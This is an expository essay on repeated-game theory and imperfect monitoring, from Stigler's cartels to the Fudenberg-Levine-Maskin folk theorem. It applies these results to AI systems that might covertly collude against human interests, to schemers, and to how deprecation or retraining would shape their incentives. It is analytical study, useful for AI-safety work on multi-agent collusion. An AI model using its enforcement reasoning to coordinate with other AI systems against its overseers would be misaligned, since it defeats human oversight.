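# Imperfect and private monitoring as a limit on repeated-game cooperation among AI agents

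## Repeated cooperation and what each side can see

Repeated games are economists' standard model of long-run relationships between parties who cannot hold each other to a contract. The same players meet repeatedly and each can cheat at any meeting, but the prospect of losing future cooperation deters them. Economists have used the model to study cartels, business partnerships and informal insurance, and biologists have used it to study reciprocity among animals.

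The model also applies to a newer problem, in which several AI systems with different goals could each gain by covertly acting together against human interests. No court would enforce such a joint scheme. What would stop each system from cheating the others, and does it matter whether the others can see the cheating?

According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, repeated cooperation requires players patient enough to care about later rounds, enough information to base rewards and punishments on what players did, and threats that players would carry out. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) applies the same conditions to groups of AI agents, where stable collusion requires members who can detect cheating and credibly punish it. The classical results concern patience and threats, and assume that players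 have the necessary information.

### One round, then many

The stage game is the single interaction that the players repeat. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which A and B choose at the same time. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A party defects when it departs from the agreed cooperation for its own gain. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. A therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever B does. B has the same payoffs, so in a single round both defect and get 0, though both would have preferred the 1 they would get if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

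In a repeated game, the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. A player who receives payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on has an average payoff of (1−δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …). The factor 1−δ scales the sum so that a constant payoff of 1 per period has an average of exactly 1.

Now suppose both players use permanent punishment, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. Suppose also that monitoring is perfect, so each player sees every past action without error. Continued cooperation gives each player an average of 1. A player who defects gets 2 once and 0 in every later period, for a discounted average of 2(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 1 ≥ 2(1−δ), or δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting averages 0.2 at δ = 0.9, so cooperation holds, but 1.2 at δ = 0.4, so cooperation fails.

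The threat also has to be one that the players would carry out. Game theorists test for this with subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. Permanent punishment meets this requirement because once both players expect defection in every period, defecting is each one's best reply.

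A harsher threat would not lower the threshold, because a player can always secure 0 by defecting. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold and stress how abrupt the change is. Below 1/2 the only equilibrium is defection in every period, but at 1/2 many others appear, including lasting cooperation.

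Patient players can sustain cooperation without permanent punishment. Suppose a defection sets off T periods of mutual defection, after which both players go back to cooperating. The defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in each of the T periods, so the threat deters defection if δ + δ² + … + δᵀ is at least 1. Two periods are enough at δ = 0.9, while δ = 0.6 requires three. A shorter punishment is useful mainly when players can punish by mistake, because under perfect monitoring nobody ever triggers it.

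These calculations all assume that B notices when A defects. If A could defect without B ever finding out, A would get 2 in every period instead of 1 for honesty, so defecting would be better for A however patient it was.

They also depend on there being no last round that both players know in advance. In a known final round, neither player has future cooperation to lose, so both defect. That leaves no cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* presents this argument alongside the related chainstore paradox, in which a shop gains nothing by fighting early entrants to its market because everyone knows it will give way to the last one. Fudenberg and Maskin accept the logic but point out that people often cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation they develop is that players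 are unsure what type of opponent they face. If there is even a small chance that the other player will cooperate until someone defects against them, a self-interested player has reason to act the same way until near the end.

### The folk theorem under perfect monitoring

Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is one case of a general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the players' actions would produce them.

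*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gave the first version of the folk theorem for players who discount the future. It covers any payoffs that give every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. It uses the permanent punishment described above, in which players respond to a deviation by playing that one-shot equilibrium forever.

In some games, though, the others can push a player well below its one-shot equilibrium payoff. The player's minimax payoff is the lowest they can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the theorem down to that level. With two players, each responds to any deviation by holding the other to its minimax payoff for a set number of periods, and then both return to the agreed path. A player who shirks during the punishment restarts it, which makes punishing worthwhile even when it hurts the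 punisher.

With three or more players this can fail, since the players may have no way to all punish one another at once. Fudenberg and Maskin's remedy is to hold the deviator to a low payoff for a while and then give the punishers a small permanent bonus. The bonus is possible only if the players' payoffs can vary separately, a condition they call full dimensionality. In their counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can reward a punisher without rewarding the deviator equally. No equilibrium in that game gives an average payoff below 1/4, although the minimax payoff is 0.

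The refinement changes nothing for the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection already holds each player to a payoff of 0. A group of AI systems, large or small, could also rely on Friedman's version if it wanted only to do better than when everyone defects.

The assumptions are still demanding. The players stay the same, know the payoffs, and know of no fixed end to the game. They are patient enough, by a standard that depends on the game. They can coordinate on a shared random draw, such as a coin toss, and they see what everyone did. Even seeing every action may not show whether a player kept to the agreement. If the agreement requires a player to act at random in certain proportions, the others see each action but not the proportions, and can only test statistically whether the record fits. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Fudenberg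 and Maskin had shown that their theorem still holds in this case, using rewards to make punishers willing to randomise as required.

Defection in every period remains an equilibrium at every δ, and the theorem does not predict that players will reach the cooperative equilibrium instead.

### What an AI system's discount factor could stand for

For a firm, δ is mostly a matter of interest rates. For an AI system it is less obvious what the number would measure.

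The simplest reading of δ is the probability that the interaction continues. A player who cares equally about every round, but expects each to be followed by another with probability 0.7, behaves as if δ were 0.7. A player who is also impatient multiplies that probability by a discount factor for impatience. Experiments with language models mostly treat δ as the continuation probability alone. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) defines it this way and compares such games with games of fixed length, while *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) tells agents in their instructions that the game has a 70% chance of continuing. In the second experiment, players receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player 0. Permanent punishment can then sustain cooperation if 3 ≥ 5(1−δ) + δ, which again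 gives a threshold of 1/2, well below the 70% chance of continuing.

A stated continuation probability fixes the game's δ, but it does not show whether a model acts on that number or how much weight the model puts on the future. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes one of Google's Gemini models working out that a 25% chance of ending leaves about four more rounds on average, and concluding that a one-off gain is short-sighted. OpenAI's model mentioned time much less often but kept cooperating.

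Outside the laboratory, the larger uncertainty is whether an agent will be replaced. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses "schemer" to mean a misaligned system that acts strategically while hiding its aims. An early schemer should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete, and those successors may well want different things. It also cannot reach an agreement with them in advance, because they do not exist yet. Repeated-game theory fits this situation poorly because it assumes a fixed set of players.

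Developers also announce some of the end dates. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The announced date looks like the known last round from which cooperation unravels. But retirement need not mean deletion. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired that model on January 5, 2026, under a commitment to preserve model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

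How much any of this lowers δ depends on what the system wants. A system that cares about its own continued operation loses its stake in the future when it goes out of service. One that cares about some state of the world still has a stake, but can no longer cooperate or punish anyone to promote it. Retraining is different because the resulting system may not share the goals of the one that made the bargain. Idowu and colleagues point out a related problem with platforms' sanctions on AI agents. It is unclear who should bear the penalty when developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. Agents that tried to punish one another would face the same problem.

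Finally, δ can reflect how often the players interact. Someone who gives next year half the weight of this year has a δ of only 0.5 in a game played annually, but about 0.998 in a game played daily. AI systems can interact far faster than that, so they seem to be well inside the range where the folk theorem applies. But shorter periods also provide less information in each period, an effect that *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes for firms that review their sales more and more often. Two AI systems might exchange thousands of messages a day and learn almost nothing from any one of them about whether the other is keeping to their agreement.

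### Perfect, public and private monitoring

Wolitzky sorts repeated games by what the players see. Under perfect monitoring, they see all past actions exactly. For example, if two neighbours take turns clearing snow from a shared path, each can look out of the window and see whether the other has done it.

A public signal is a noisy indication of past actions, and all players see the same signal. For example, when two students write an essay together and receive a single mark, the mark is a public signal of their effort. A poor mark may mean that somebody slacked or that the examiner was in a bad mood, but each student sees the same mark and knows that the other has seen it. The standard economic example is a market price, which falls both when a cartel member secretly overproduces and when demand is weak.

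A private signal is noisy information about other players' actions that only one player sees. Suppose two friends promise to keep each other's secrets, and each hears only some of the gossip. One may hear a worrying rumour while the other doesn't know there is anything to explain. A firm's usual private signal is its own sales.

These categories assume that players receive information automatically, but often they have to choose whether to observe each other. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004) shows how this can undermine cooperation. If observation is costly and each player is certain the other will cooperate, neither has a reason to observe, so the first defection goes unseen and the threat of permanent punishment doesn't deter it. The paper still proves a folk theorem, however large the observation cost, using strategies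 in which players randomise enough to make observation worthwhile and check on each other only occasionally.

### Stigler's secret price cuts

The study of imperfect monitoring began with cartels. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) asked why some groups of firms manage to keep prices high while others fail. He argued that policing the agreement is a problem of information, and that enforcement consists basically of detecting secret price cuts. A member who secretly cuts its price wins customers from the others, but it loses this advantage once they find out, because either they match the cut or the member withdraws it.

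Cheating is easier to detect when a firm offers secret price cuts to more customers. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one price cut, its chance of hearing about at least one is 63% when the firm offers the cut to 100 customers, and above 99.99% for 1,000. Cartels should therefore hold up well against small buyers and less well where a few large buyers can bargain in private. They should hold up best against governments that open sealed bids in public, which comes close to perfect monitoring.

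Elsewhere a firm has to infer cheating from its own lost customers, some of whom would have left anyway. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player should lose about 15 rounds in 50. Losing 20 could be bad luck, but losing 400 in 1,000, the same proportion, is nearly seven standard deviations above the expected number, so the player should leave the table. Similarly, in Stigler's own calculations, with two sellers and 95% of customers returning each round, a cheat can raise its sales by 6.9% before arousing suspicion if there are 20 buyers, but by only 1.5% if there are 400.

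Stigler expected that when conspirators could detect cheating only slowly or incompletely, they would set prices only a little above the competitive level, so that cheating gained little, or limit the agreement to areas they could police.

Punishing suspected cheating can also start needless price wars. Stigler's illustrative rule is to suspect a rival when the number of old customers a firm loses and the number of them that rival gains are both more than one standard deviation above average. He estimates that chance alone produces this combination about 10% of the time. A firm that responded to every such signal with a price war would start one about every ten rounds against a rival that had never cheated.

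## Punishment when everyone sees the same noisy signal

Stigler's firms each had to infer cheating from their own lost customers. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a simpler version of his problem, in which every firm sees the same market price. Because the price is a public signal, all the firms know at any moment whether they should be cooperating or punishing.

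### Price wars without cheating

In Green and Porter's model, several firms sell an identical product, and each decides every period how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, but it also depends on random changes in demand that no firm observes directly. Each firm knows the price and its own output but never sees what the others produced.

The firms agree on each firm's restricted output, a trigger price and a length of punishment. They start by producing the restricted amounts, which keeps the price high, and continue as long as the price stays at or above the trigger. If the price falls below the trigger, every firm switches to its Cournot output, the amount it would produce in the equilibrium of a single round. The firms produce that amount for the agreed number of periods, whatever the price does, and then return to restricted output.

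A firm that secretly produces more earns more this period, but it also makes a price war more likely. At the agreed output, the gain from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from that extra risk, so each firm does best by keeping to the agreement. Price wars still break out because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger even when no firm has cheated.

Each firm can work out that its rivals had no reason to overproduce, so a low price is evidence only about demand. Why, then, do the firms still carry out the punishment?

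A firm that held back its output while the others produced their Cournot outputs would only lose money. The firms as a group would gain by calling off the price war, which they know was triggered by bad luck. But if they expected to overlook low prices, overproducing would carry no penalty, and they would stop restraining output in the good periods too.

Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, in which each week outside a price war has a 2.5% chance of starting one and each war lasts ten weeks. The industry then has about one war a year and is in one roughly a fifth of the time. They chose these numbers to be close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

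In this model, price wars sustain collusion. Economists had usually read them as evidence that collusion was failing, and some concluded that regulators did not need to step in. Simple trial-and-error learning programs can learn similar behaviour. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues found that these programs learned to collude in a market adapted from Green and Porter's, and that they started price wars after drops in demand as well as after cheating.

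The model applies only to industries in which firms can adjust nothing but how much they produce. Even if they suspected one firm of cheating, they could not punish only that firm, because a price war hurts everyone, including the firms a cheater would have harmed.

### How much false alarms cost

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier can show how large this loss is. Suppose that neither player sees the other's action, but both see the same good or bad signal after each round. The signal is good with probability p if both cooperated and with a lower probability q if one of them defected. Players must also be unable to infer each other's actions from their own payoffs. Wolitzky, whose lectures analyse a game of this form, treats the numbers in the payoff table as averages, so that what a player receives in a round depends only on its own action and the signal.

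If p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a round in which everyone cooperates has a 10% chance of producing a bad signal, and a defection raises that chance to 50%.

Suppose first that the players respond to any bad signal by defecting forever. Let V be the average payoff while they are still cooperating. This round pays 1, and with probability p they are in the same position next round, so

V = (1−δ) + δpV, which gives V = (1−δ)/(1−δp).

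A player who defects once gets 2 this round, but the other player keeps cooperating only with probability q, so the defector's total payoff is 2(1−δ) + δqV. Cooperating is at least as good if δ(2p−q) ≥ 1. With these numbers, δ must be at least 0.77, compared with 0.5 under perfect monitoring.

Greater patience makes the threat more effective but lowers the payoff V, from 0.53 at δ = 0.9 to 0.09 at δ = 0.99. The first false alarm arrives after ten rounds on average, however patient the players are. Those ten rounds make up much of what the players care about at δ = 0.9, but at δ = 0.99 most of the weight falls on later rounds, when the players have probably stopped cooperating for good. As δ approaches 1, V approaches 0, the payoff from never cooperating.

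### Milder punishment

Patient players can do much better by punishing less. They can, for example, defect for a fixed number of rounds and then resume cooperating. At δ = 0.99, four rounds of mutual defection after each bad signal are enough to deter cheating. The players then cooperate for about ten rounds at a time, defect for four, and earn an average payoff of 0.72.

Alternatively, the agents can use a shared random draw after each bad signal to decide whether to ignore it or defect forever. They should make the probability of punishment as low as they can without making defection worthwhile.

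| Response to a bad signal | Average payoff at δ = 0.9 | Average payoff at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect forever | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Defect for the fewest rounds that deter cheating | 0.73 (5 rounds) | 0.72 (4 rounds) |
| Defect forever, with the lowest probability that deters cheating | 0.75 (37%) | 0.75 (3.4%) |

The payoff in the last row is the same at both discount factors. To see why, let L be the future payoff that each player loses when the signal is bad rather than good, measured in units of one round's payoff. Defecting gains 1 now and raises the chance of a bad signal by p−q. To deter it, (p−q)L must be at least 1, so L must be at least 1/(p−q), or 2.5 here. Honest players also get bad signals, with probability 1−p, and so lose (1−p)L per round on average. The best they can achieve is therefore

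1 − (1−p)/(p−q) = 1 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.75.

The discount factor δ drops out because more patient players can punish less often but lose more from each punishment, and the two effects cancel exactly. Cooperation is possible only if δ is at least 0.77, but raising δ further brings no additional gain.

This limit applies to symmetric pure strategies, in which both players take the same action after every history of signals, without randomizing. Under such strategies, the players can respond to a bad signal only by lowering both their payoffs.

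### Subtler defections

Now suppose that a defection is harder to notice, so that one player's defection raises the chance of a bad signal by only 5 percentage points, from 10% to 15%. The loss after a bad signal would have to be 20 to deter it, and honest players would incur that loss in a tenth of all rounds. They would lose an average of 2 per round to punishments and gain only 1 from cooperating. Symmetric punishment therefore supports no cooperation, however patient the players are.

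With these payoffs, players can sustain cooperation only if a defection more than doubles the frequency of bad signals. The increase in percentage points matters less than how rare false alarms are. If p were 0.99 and q were 0.94, a defection would again add 5 percentage points, but it would make bad signals six times as frequent, and sufficiently patient players could get 0.8.

The calculation keeps the gain from defecting at 1, which may be too high for a subtle defection. A partner who does slightly less than its share is hard to catch but may not gain much. If the harder-to-notice defection gained only 0.25, and the players had no other profitable way to defect, they could get 0.5 even with p = 0.9 and q = 0.85. To prevent cooperation, a defection would have to be both profitable and easy to mistake for bad luck.

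### Choosing what to punish

Firms watching a price can choose how low it must fall before they punish, a choice players don't have when there are only two possible signals. If the firms set a lower trigger, they have fewer false alarms but also catch less cheating, so they need a harsher punishment.

Suppose the bad signal in the example comes in two grades, awful and poor. An awful signal appears 1% of the time when both players cooperate and 20% of the time when one defects. A poor signal appears 9% of the time when both cooperate and 30% of the time when one defects, so the totals are still 10% and 50%. If the players ignore poor signals and punish only awful ones, the loss after an awful signal has to be about 5.3, more than twice the earlier figure, but players who cooperate incur it in only 1% of rounds. Their best payoff rises from 0.75 to about 0.95.

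Porter often found it best for a cartel to make its punishment permanent, according to a survey by Pearce quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005). The cartel's ability to choose its trigger helps to reconcile this result with the case for mild punishment. A cartel that can set its trigger very low will rarely punish by mistake, so it can punish severely. In the two-signal game, the players cannot change the false-alarm rate of one every ten rounds, so they have to reduce the punishment instead.

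Firms can also reduce the temptation to cheat by producing more than the amount that would maximise their joint profit. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, showed that a cartel should generally do this even in periods when everyone is cooperating. It gives up some profit in those periods to have fewer or shorter price wars. The best output rises or stays the same as demand becomes noisier and as the number of firms increases. With very many firms, it approaches the Cournot level, so hardly any collusion remains. Stigler had expected much the same of cartels that detect cheating poorly.

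Green and Porter's analysis and Porter's separate one both assume a trigger price and a punishment of fixed length. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, dropped that assumption and looked for the best symmetric equilibrium of any form. They found that, although firms could base their output on the whole history of prices, an optimal equilibrium needs only two output levels and two sets of prices. The firms produce the cooperative amount until the price leaves one set. They then switch to the punishment amount and produce that until the price leaves the other set, rather than for a fixed number of periods.

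They reduced the repeated game to a family of one-round games. In each, a player's payoff is what it earns today plus the value of the future that follows the signal, and the future after every possible signal must itself be an equilibrium. The derivation of 0.75 above works the same way.

The firms use only two regimes because it is better to confine punishment to the prices that most strongly suggest cheating and make it as severe as possible. After each period they therefore either restart the best equilibrium or begin the worst one. Graded punishment, with a slightly worse future after a slightly disappointing price and a much worse one after a terrible price, would cover a wider range of prices. Pearce's survey points out that this means including prices that distinguish less well between honest and dishonest behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma the worst equilibrium is permanent defection,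 so the last row of the table combines the harshest available punishment with a low probability of using it.

### Tit-for-tat after a mistake

Researchers who run computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma came to a similar view of forgiveness. Tit-for-tat, one of the best-known strategies in these tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Here the players see each other's individual actions, but occasionally one of them does the opposite of what it intended.

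Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and A defects by accident in round 5. In round 6, B copies that defection while A copies B's cooperation in round 5. In round 7 they swap roles, and they keep taking turns defecting until another error occurs. Each gets 2 and −1 in alternate rounds, an average of 0.5 instead of the 1 they would get from mutual cooperation. The next error may restore cooperation or leave both defecting.

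*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares three remedies. A generous version of tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after the other player has defected, so the cycle of retaliation soon ends. A contrite version accepts retaliation that its own mistake provoked. If A defected by accident in round 5, B would retaliate in round 6, A would not retaliate in turn, and both would cooperate again in round 7. Pavlov switches its action whenever its last payoff was low. After the same mistake, two Pavlov players would both defect in round 6, receive low payoffs, and return to cooperation in round 7.

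Wu and Axelrod found that generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, but that contrition was even better at restoring cooperation quickly against players that had. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player that forgave more than half of all defections would make defecting profitable for the other player, however patient that other player was. Contrition requires a player to know that it made the mistake. If A cooperated and B misread that as defection, A would see B's retaliation as unprovoked.

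How well a strategy does in a tournament also depends on which other strategies enter. Tournament results are evidence about what tends to work, whereas 0.75 is an upper bound on what any symmetric pure-strategy equilibrium of that game can achieve.

### Partnerships that stay inefficient

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) showed that the loss can persist even when the players are free to use asymmetric strategies. Two partners each choose how much effort to put into a project, and each sees only whether it succeeds. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, capped at 1. Each partner gains 1 from a success and loses c times the square of their own effort.

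At c = 2.8, partners who play once get about 0.27 each. They put in too little effort because each ignores the benefit to the other. If they could commit to the ideal effort, they would get about 0.36 each. In the repeated game, their average payoff is at most 0.30 for every discount factor below 1.

Sufficiently patient partners can reach 0.30 with a strategy that produces no false alarms. Each puts in an effort of 1/2, which makes success certain, and after any failure both go back to the one-round effort forever. A failure can then happen only if somebody shirked. An effort of 1/2 is more than the ideal of about 0.36 each, but at the ideal level the project would fail 29% of the time with nobody at fault.

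Radner and colleagues also explain informally why patience does not close the gap. A partner whose effort nobody can see needs a better future after a success than after a failure. The partner's overall payoff is the average of these two futures, so the future after a success must be better than that average. When both partners' efforts are hidden, a success must make both partners' futures better than average at the same time. That is impossible if the average is already as good as the partnership can deliver, so the average has to be lower.

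The problem largely disappears when only one side's effort is hidden, as when an employer can't observe a worker's effort but the worker can see what the employer does. The employer can then reward the worker after a success by taking less for itself, and if both are patient enough, they can get arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome.

Shifting payoff between two players whose actions are both hidden is harder if the signal does not indicate which of them defected. Wolitzky considers this for the two-signal game. If A had to give up payoff to B after a bad signal, A would have more reason to cooperate, but B would gain from bad signals and so have more reason to defect. Such a transfer can replace mutual punishment only if the signal is stronger evidence of defection by one player than by the other.

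## The folk theorem for noisy public signals

In the two-signal game, the players lose a quarter of the gains from cooperation to false alarms. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that sufficiently patient players can avoid nearly all of this loss if the signal helps to show who deviated. The players can then make the suspect worse off and the other player better off, so the group loses almost nothing.

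The proof relies on a method from Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, which extends their work on cartels. They search for sets of payoffs instead of strategies.

### Today's payoff and promised payoffs

A strategy specifies an action after every sequence of signals. Even if the signal takes only two values, there are more than a million possible sequences after 20 rounds, so checking them one by one is impractical.

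Considering only perfect public equilibria makes the search for equilibria manageable. In a perfect public equilibrium, each player uses a public strategy, meaning that its actions depend only on the signals everyone has seen, and after any sequence of signals the strategies from then on form a Nash equilibrium. Each player remembers its own past actions, but it loses nothing by ignoring them if the others use public strategies, because its actions affect their later play only through the signals. The restriction can matter when players randomise. As Wolitzky points out, a player's own past action then helps it work out what the others probably did, and some equilibria use that information.

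In a perfect public equilibrium, the game after any signal looks just like the game at the start. Each player's payoff v therefore splits into two parts:

v = (1−δ) × today's payoff + δ × the average promised payoff.

The promised payoff is the player's average payoff from the next round on, and it can depend on the signal. The promises must ensure that no player can gain by changing today's action. As in the cartel analysis, players can promise only payoffs that they could reach in equilibrium.

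That last requirement seems circular, but Abreu and colleagues used it as a test. They call a set of payoffs self-generating if the players can achieve every payoff in it by combining some action today with promised future payoffs from the same set.

Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, gives an example with only two members. The players cooperate after a good signal, defect after a bad one, and remember nothing older. Suppose the signal is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one defects and 0.2 if both defect, and that δ is 0.95. The set then contains payoffs of about 0.72 each, for rounds in which they cooperate, and 0.57 each, for rounds in which they defect:

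0.72 = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.57)

0.57 = 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × (0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.57)

A player who defects when it should cooperate gets 0.71 instead of 0.72, and one who cooperates when it should defect gets 0.56 instead of 0.57. Both deviations lower the player's payoff, so the set is self-generating.

Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff because we can build an equilibrium strategy that achieves it. Players start with any payoff in the set as their target and play the actions that produce it. When the signal arrives, the payoff promised after that signal becomes the new target. It also belongs to the set, so some actions and further promises produce it too. Repeating this step gives a complete strategy in which no player can ever gain from a single deviation. In a discounted game with bounded payoffs, this also rules out gains from longer series of deviations.

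The set has to be bounded for this to work. Otherwise the players could justify a payoff of 1 today by promising 1/δ tomorrow, justify that promise with one of 1/δ² the day after, and so on, without ever receiving anything.

The largest bounded self-generating set is the set of all perfect public equilibrium payoffs. To find it, one can start with every feasible payoff, discard those that the players cannot achieve by promising future payoffs from the remaining set, and repeat. If the players can use a shared random draw, more patience never shrinks this set, and a noisier version of the same signal never enlarges it. Wolitzky credits the second result to Kandori.

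### Paying the other player

We can compare the earlier two-valued signal with one that has three possible values: clean, a mark against A, or a mark against B.

| | Good, bad | Clean, mark against A, mark against B |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| **Only A defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| **Only B defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

Under either signal, a defection adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a bad result, so a penalty worth 2.5 rounds of cooperation deters it. With the first signal, both players have to bear that penalty. With the second, the player who gets a mark can transfer 2.5 to the other. Honest players still each get a mark in a tenth of rounds, but on average they receive as much as they give, so each gets 1 per round instead of the 0.75 they would get with the first signal.

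Payments cannot make the first signal support cooperation, because the player receiving them would gain from bad signals. It would not help if A's defections had a larger effect on the signal than B's, since a defection by either player would still make the same value more likely.

Fudenberg and colleagues stated two rank conditions that the signal must meet. Each action that A could choose while the others keep to the agreement gives a probability to each value of the signal, and these probabilities can be written as a row of numbers. The agreed actions have individual full rank for A if these rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. If A has m actions, the rows then form a matrix of rank m, and promises exist that would make A willing to take any of its actions.

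Pairwise full rank concerns two players at once and uses a matrix that combines A's m rows with B's n rows. The rank of this matrix is at most m+n−1, because both sets of rows can reproduce the signal distribution that arises when nobody deviates. The agreed actions have pairwise full rank for A and B if the rank equals this maximum. In that case, no deviation by A produces the same signal distribution as a deviation by B.

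The theorem requires individual full rank for every combination of unrandomised actions. For every two players, at least one combination, possibly randomised, must have pairwise full rank. The players' payoffs must also be able to vary separately, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem. Under these conditions, for any payoffs strictly inside the feasible set that give each player more than its minimax payoff, there is a threshold below 1 such that the players can sustain those payoffs in a perfect public equilibrium whenever δ exceeds it.

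In the prisoner's dilemma each player has two actions, so pairwise full rank means a rank of 2+2−1 = 3. A two-valued signal gives a matrix with only two columns, which cannot have a rank of 3, so the signal needs at least three values. The clean-or-marked signal meets the condition. The need for a third value also explains why Radner, Myerson and Maskin's partners, who saw only success or failure, stayed inefficient.

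Full rank is sufficient for the theorem but not always necessary for efficiency. Van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2015) showed in *Efficient outcomes in repeated games with limited monitoring* that players can reach exactly efficient payoffs with limited monitoring in games where their actions interfere strongly with each other.

The simplest way to pass the test is to have a separate signal about each player. In Wolitzky's version, each player's signal is good with probability p if that player cooperates and q if it defects, independently of the other player's signal. The two signals together have four possible values. A player whose signal is bad pays the other 1/(p−q), and if it refuses, both defect forever. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a player who refuses saves 2.5 now but loses 1 in every later round, so paying is worthwhile if δ/(1−δ) is at least 2.5, or δ ≥ 0.71. AI agents that see only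 whether a joint task succeeded are in the position of Radner's partners. A shared log of each agent's errors would bring them closer to Wolitzky's case.

### Paying without money

Players without money can compensate each other through future play. For example, A can compensate B by cooperating in a round in which B defects. This is inefficient, because such a round gives the two players a total payoff of 1, while mutual cooperation gives them 2.

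Players who insist on an average payoff of exactly 1 each cannot create incentives this way. They would have to cooperate in every round after every signal, so their future play would not depend on the signal and each would defect. Levin uses this argument to show why players generally cannot achieve exact efficiency when every signal can occur whatever they do.

If the players aim for payoffs slightly below 1, they have some room to shift future payoffs between them. If they aim for 0.95 each at δ = 0.99, a penalty of 2.5 rounds' payoff changes a player's average future payoff by only about 0.025. The players can lower A's average future payoff by that amount and raise B's equally by changing how often they both cooperate, both defect, or let one exploit the other.

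But repeated penalties could push the promised payoffs to the edge of what is feasible. Fudenberg and colleagues' proof therefore uses a set of payoffs with a smoothly curved boundary, just inside the feasible ones. From a point on the boundary, a penalty is a step along a tangent to the curve, so it ends slightly outside the set. The players have a little slack to absorb this overshoot, because today's payoff of 1 is above their target and their promises can average slightly less than the target. If 1−δ falls tenfold, the step and the slack both fall about tenfold, but the overshoot falls a hundredfold. If the players are patient enough, the slack covers the overshoot, which makes the set self-generating.

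### Signals that only count defectors

The theorem can apply even if a defection by A looks exactly like a defection by B when both should be cooperating. Defections look alike in Green and Porter's cartels, for example, because members see a price that depends on total output. According to a passage from the 1994 paper quoted in *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), Green and Porter's equilibria are inefficient only because they are symmetric, and even slight asymmetry restores the folk theorem.

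For example, suppose the signal in a prisoner's dilemma has three values, and their probabilities depend only on whether nobody, one player or both players defected. If both are meant to cooperate but one defects, the signal does not show which. Now suppose they agree that A will defect at random in 2% of rounds. If B defects as well, they will sometimes defect in the same round, which makes the signal typical of two defectors more likely. A cannot cause that alone. The players can therefore have A pay B when the signal suggests one defector, and B pay A much more when it suggests two.

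The agreement reduces the players' payoffs only slightly, because A defects so rarely. But for the same reason the signal seldom exposes B, so the payments must differ by about 100 rounds' worth of cooperation to deter B. The theorem allows such a large difference to depend on a noisy signal if the players are patient enough.

### How patient is patient enough?

Fudenberg and colleagues hold the signal's quality fixed and let δ approach 1. In that limit, it matters whether the players can tell deviations apart but not how well. With Wolitzky's separate signals and monetary payments, the required patience is easy to calculate:

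| Rise in the chance of a bad signal if a player defects | Payment after a bad signal | Lowest δ at which players will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percentage points | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 5 points | 20 | 0.95 |
| 1 point | 100 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 points | 1,000 | 0.999 |

The second row shows the subtle defection that symmetric punishment could deter only at too great a loss. With a separate signal about each player, fairly patient players can deter it and keep the full gains from cooperation.

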